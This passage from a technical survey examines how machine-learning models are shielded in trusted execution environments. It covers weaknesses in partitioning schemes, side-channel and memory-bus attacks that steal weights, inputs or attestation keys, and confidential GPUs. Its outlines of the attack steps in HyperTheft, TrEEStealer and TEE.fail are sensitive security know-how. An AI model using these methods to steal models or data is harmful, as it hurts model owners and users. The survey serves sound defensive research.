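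The other objection to GroupCover is its overhead. Mao and colleagues note that it keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE, so the number of exchanges with the GPU grows with the depth of the network. Zheng and colleagues also consider the overhead too high. Their view of its security is unclear, since they say GroupCover has the best balance of security and overhead among earlier schemes but rate its security "low" in a table.

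MirageNet's disguise, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret mixture of random filters from each convolution filter. The GPU applies the altered filters, the random ones and some decoys, and the TEE adds the missing mixture back to the results. ConvShatter also shuffles the filters and the input channels within them. Zheng and colleagues argue, without proof, that the altered filters no longer resemble the public ones and that an attacker can't pick out the decoys because their sizes and other statistics match those of real filters.

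To save work, the efficient version of ConvShatter subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer, which leaves the differences between filters exposed. For example, if two filters are (3, 4) and (4, −3) and the mixture is (10, 20), the GPU receives (−7, −16) and (−6, −23). Their difference is (−1, 7), the same as between the original filters. An attacker could therefore compare these differences with the corresponding ones in the backbone, but would still have to undo the shuffling and set aside the random filters.

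Zheng and colleagues also describe a version in which each filter has its own mixture. This amounts to a low-rank mask made from filters the GPU already holds, although the attacker has to work out which ones were used.

Zheng and colleagues report that ConvShatter reduced the best existing attacks to random guessing. But they assume an attacker with up to 10% of the training data, who should be able to beat random guessing by ignoring the disguised weights and fine-tuning the backbone. The attacks they tested therefore probably started from weights that the disguise had made useless. The claimed 16% reduction in overhead compared with similar schemes is also uncertain, because the figure in the abstract still has a drafting note beside it to fill in the actual value.

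## When the trusted hardware itself leaks

An attacker outside a TEE can observe side effects of the computation inside it, such as the memory addresses it uses. Researchers have recovered weights, training data and cryptographic keys from these side effects. Most designers of partitioned models, however, assume that the TEE keeps its keys, masks and private layers secret.

### Side channels in the simulation definition

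A side channel adds one item to the attacker's view. Write *τ(w, x)* for the trace that the device produces when it runs a model with weights *w* on input *x*. The simulator now has to fake

(View, *τ(w, x)*)

from the same leakage *L(w)* and the same black-box answers as before.

Suppose the whole model is in the TEE and one neuron computes ReLU(*x* − *t*) but has too little influence on the output to ever change the label. Suppose also that the attacker can tell whether the neuron's result is zero. When *x* = 3, the result is 1 if *t* = 2 and 0 if *t* = 5. The two models give the same label on every input, so a simulator that has only labels can't reliably fake the traces of both, as in the two-layer example.

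A proof that leaves the trace *τ* out of the attacker's view may still be correct, but it covers only attackers who ignore the trace. One fix is to add *τ* to the leakage. The theorem then covers attackers who use the trace, but the guarantee is weaker because someone still has to work out how much the trace reveals. The other fix is to write the program so that its trace is the same for all weights and inputs.

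Knowing when a neuron is at zero can be enough to measure its weights, even without confidence scores or the label. The neuron from the earlier extraction example, ReLU(3*x₁* + 6*x₂* − 3), switches on at *x₁* = 1 when *x₂* is 0, and at *x₂* = 0.5 when *x₁* is 0. The second weight is therefore twice the first, and the constant is minus the first. Halving the search range twenty times would locate each switch to within a millionth of the starting range. The attacker also sees which side the neuron is active on, which reveals the sign that label-only attackers struggled for years to recover.

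### Repeated ciphertexts

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) protects a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext of a block depends only on its contents and its address, so writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Adding a counter to each block would prevent this, but the counters would use memory and slow access. The physical machine's owner can't decrypt the blocks, but on SEV they can read the ciphertext and see whether a write changed it.

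ReLU produces many repeated values, even though two 32-bit fractions are rarely equal. It turns every negative number into zero, and programs often store its results in memory that already holds zeros.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, used these repeats to build working copies of networks. Their attacker is a cloud host that sends the victim no queries and doesn't know its architecture. The host knows only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the network returns a class or a number. The attack has three steps:

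1. The attacker collects pictures of the same type but from other classes, trains many networks of their own on two-class tasks, and records the trace of each.
2. They train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. It compresses a trace, which can contain millions of records, into 64 numbers and expands those into a surrogate's weights. Training rewards surrogates that perform the task well, whether or not their weights resemble the original ones. This took about seven and a half hours on an older gaming GPU.
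3. They record the victim running once and feed the trace to the hypernetwork. For a victim with ten classes, they record ten runs, one for each class, and build ten surrogates that each recognise one class.

The victims below were 90 to 95% accurate.

| Victim | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet, chest X-rays, 2 classes | 86–89% |
| ResNet, CIFAR10 photographs, 2 classes | 78–82% |
| ResNet, ImageNet photographs, 10 classes | 68–73% |
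| The same, with 21 surrogates voting on each class | 91–94% |
| ViT with only its attention layers in the TEE, ImageNet, 10 classes | 78–85% |

The last victim is a partitioned model, and the attacker could read its layers outside the trusted hardware. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these layers helped the hypernetwork, so the accuracy doesn't measure the side channel alone.

The surrogates also raised the accuracy of membership inference from 50% to between 57 and 66%, compared with 67 to 81% for an attacker with the victim's weights. A fully shielded model on leaky hardware can therefore be less secure than the black-box baseline that researchers use to judge partitions. When the attacker did have suitable pictures to label, starting from a generated surrogate reduced the queries needed to match the victim from at least 80% of the size of the victim's training set to about 15%.

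Most of these traces came from a simulation. The only tool that could record individual writes on SEV didn't work with the current firmware, so Yuan and colleagues imitated it with an instrumentation program. They found that the two tools produced identical traces on the programs both could handle, and that the attack still worked when 63 of every 64 writes were missing. For ViT, they used a coarser tool that compares whole pages of memory.

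It is also unclear how much of the surrogates' accuracy comes from the victim's weights. Each surrogate learns to recognise the class of the picture the victim was processing, and the trace depends on both the picture and the weights. If a trace revealed enough of the picture, that information alone might produce a fair classifier.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same team's next attack, reconstructs input pictures from traces. The attacker first runs the protected network on their own pictures and trains a model to turn the traces back into images. The team then reconstructed other people's inputs and checked whether the victim network gave each reconstruction the same label as the original. For handwritten digits, the labels matched in 95 to 98% of cases when the Glow compiler had turned the network into a standalone program, and in 60 to 67% when the network ran in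 PyTorch. Compiled programs use memory more compactly, which produces more repeats.

An attacker who owns the device gains little from reconstructing inputs they already have. The risk to the model's owner comes from training the model inside a TEE on someone else's machine. Surrogates trained on reconstructed digits agreed with the victim model on 97% to nearly 100% of test images under PyTorch and two compilers, and on 82% to 90% under TensorFlow.

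Newer processors stop software from reading the ciphertext. Intel's TDX returns zeros to any outside program that tries, and AMD added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding. Yuan and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before writing them to memory, so that a zero would become a different tiny number each time.

### Branches and memory addresses

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of comparisons. A tree for loan applications might first check whether the applicant is over 50, then whether their income exceeds a threshold, and so on until it reaches a label. Software usually implements each comparison as a branch, an instruction that sends the processor to one of two places in the code.

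In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) stole trees from TEEs by observing these branches. On Intel's Xeon 6 processors, they recovered the path through an SGX enclave from a register that records the last 194 branches taken. On AMD SEV, they paused the virtual machine after each instruction and used page faults and performance counters to see which branch it had taken. Both methods require control of the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and a TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

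The attacker finds the age threshold in the example by varying the age between 0 and 100 and watching the first branch. Seven queries narrow the threshold to within a year. An attacker who saw only labels would miss this comparison whenever both branches led to the same label. The queries also pass through other comparisons, so the attacker gradually learns about those thresholds without targeting them.

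Sander and colleagues recovered entire trees, including the order of the comparisons, from an interface that returned no confidence scores. They say their method needs fewer queries than any earlier attack. They found vulnerable code in the widely used libraries OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn.

Neural networks are less exposed, because multiplying matrices takes the same steps in the same order whatever the numbers are. However, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular libraries often compute activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, with memory accesses that depend on secret values. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who describe ordinary networks as free of the mainstream side channels. The 2025 paper's attack on a small network in an SGX enclave recovered first-layer weights and constants with about 20 runs per parameter, after a calibration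 phase. Earlier attacks that used only a model's answers needed about 100 per parameter on simpler networks.

This weakness matters for partitioned models because designs such as Slalom and ShadowNet keep these non-linear steps in the TEE. The masks hide the product *xW* from the GPU, but an attacker who can see which ReLU results are zero knows which entries of *xW* are positive. Knowing an entry's sign reveals less than an equation would, but an attacker who can choose *x* may be able to find an input at which the entry changes sign.

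### Probes on the memory bus

Someone who connects a probe to the wires between the processor and its memory can read ciphertext even when software can't. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced such an attack in *TEE.fail* in October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their device uses ordinary electronic parts costing less than $1,000. SecurityWeek describes it as an interposer, which sits between the processor and the memory and records the traffic.

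The attack exploits the same repetition as HyperTheft. If a block of memory can hold only 16 different values, at most 16 ciphertexts will ever appear at its address. An attacker who learns which ciphertext corresponds to which value can read that block. The attack extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD's latest version of SEV with Ciphertext Hiding switched on, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

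An attestation key is more useful to a model thief than a trace, because the thief can use it to sign a false statement about what their machine is running. The model owner's server will then send the weights' decryption key to a program the thief controls, which gives the thief every shielded weight at once, along with any secrets used to disguise the offloaded ones. The researchers showed that stolen keys also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads without any TEE.

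Two attacks earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Intel (2025), they affected its third-generation Xeon processors, while TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5 memory and to fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel replied that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix.

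Vendors' exclusion of attackers with physical access is easier to defend for a data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the guards, than for a model on a customer's own machine. There the attacker has physical access from the start, so the vendors exclude the person the model's owner is worried about.

These three attacks all target servers. On a phone, TrustZone controls access to memory but doesn't itself encrypt it, so a probe might read the weights directly. But many phones have their memory chips stacked on top of the processor, which makes a probe much harder to connect.

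### Programs with a fixed access pattern

A data-oblivious program uses the same memory addresses and branches whatever its secrets are. ReLU needs little extra computation to meet this requirement. The program computes a number that is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and multiplies *x* by it. A decision tree needs more extra computation, because the program has to visit every node. A tree with 1,000 nodes that normally needs at most ten comparisons would need 1,000.

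Obliviousness makes simulation easy, because the simulator can run the program with zeros in place of the secrets and record the addresses. But the definition doesn't cover the values a program writes to those addresses. The oblivious ReLU still stores a zero for every negative number, so an attacker who can read ciphertext would see the same repeats as before.

*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to training networks with hundreds of thousands of outputs, such as those that recommend products. Computing every output for every training example would be slow, so fast training methods select a few neurons that are likely to respond strongly. They sort the neurons into buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar ones together, then look in the bucket that matches the example. A host that sees which neurons the program fetches can infer something about the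 example.

TENNOR reverses the search by going through the neurons and fetching the matching training examples for each one, using operations that hide which examples it fetches. It also checks several neighbouring buckets in a single table, where the usual method would use 50 tables.

In a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, TENNOR processed each batch 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on Oblivious RAM, the general technique that HOP uses. One training run took about 26 minutes instead of 208 hours. Both versions hide their access patterns, so the speed-up doesn't measure how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training.

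Qu and colleagues prove their result with a simulator and state its limits. The host may learn which of an example's features are non-zero, although hiding this would add at most 0.07% to the running time. They exclude attacks based on timing or power use, and they don't claim that the compiled program is oblivious, since a compiler can turn branch-free code back into branches.

An ordinary dense layer needs little of this machinery, because it already reads all its weights in a fixed order. Language models that use only some of their weights for each token would be harder to protect. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses roughly 3 billion of its approximately 30 billion weights for each token. Hiding which weights it uses by computing with all of them would take about ten times as much arithmetic.

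### Whole models on protected GPUs

The speed argument for partitioning depends on the GPU being outside the TEE, but NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs can now be inside it. In confidential mode, the GPU is assigned to a confidential virtual machine on the processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The machine's owner can no longer read the weights or intermediate values on the GPU, so the model's owner doesn't need to disguise them.

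The slowdown is small for most language models. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on Hopper's H100, and the loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200. Most of the delay comes from moving data, because every transfer requires extra copies between protected and unprotected memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified these transfers as an important cause, and another that found a larger delay when a server switched between models.

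Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing reduces the Blackwell B200's performance by about 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they tested with and without protection on the same machine and changed no other settings. They attribute the loss to a fixed delay on each operation that involves the processor, which matters less with larger batches, and to encrypting traffic between GPUs. The speed of the GPU's own arithmetic didn't change.

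Amulet slows models down far more than this, and its proof has gaps. An owner whose customers have confidential GPUs would get better protection and more speed by shielding the whole model.

Some customers may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran a language model with seven billion weights on a recent Intel server CPU, and it produced text faster than people read, even under SGX or TDX. They argue that CPUs with these protections can be cheaper than a confidential H100 and, in some respects, more secure.

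Shielding the whole model still requires the owner to trust the chip makers, their firmware and their attestation keys. TEE.fail shows what happens if the keys leak. With a confidential GPU, the owner has to trust two devices and the connection between them.

### Consumer devices

The H100, H200 and B200 are products for data centres. They don't help a developer whose customers have phones or gaming PCs.

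Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) may eventually help on phones. It adds protected virtual machines, called realms, whose memory the main operating system and the hypervisor can't read. An app could run its model in a realm without having to be one of the few trusted programs in TrustZone's secure world. But a realm can use a GPU or NPU only if that processor can work safely on the realm's protected memory. CCA's overhead on a phone also can't be predicted from the overheads measured on Intel and NVIDIA servers. Chrapek and colleagues considered Arm's TEEs too scarce, even among cloud providers, to include in their tests.

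Huang and colleagues list two places where a whole model could run on existing phones, TrustZone and protected virtual machines. Android's hypervisor isolates these virtual machines from the rest of the system. TZ-LLM showed that a model in TrustZone can also use the NPU, with a fairly small delay. An app developer usually can't install such a system without the phone's manufacturer, which controls what runs in the secure world.

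Partitioning is therefore unnecessary where the accelerator can join the TEE and the protected memory can hold the model. It is still useful on devices whose manufacturers allow neither, including most gaming PCs and many phones.

Hardware leaks are a poor reason to prefer a partition. Running the whole model in the TEE gives an attacker longer traces to study, but a partition keeps its most valuable secrets there too, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key would get them in either case. A partition also exposes the offloaded part to attackers with no hardware skills. ArrowRevelio, for example, needs only the public backbone and a file copied from the untrusted side. Stealing a model from a fully shielded device would take a flaw in the hardware, a probe on the memory bus or a large number of queries.
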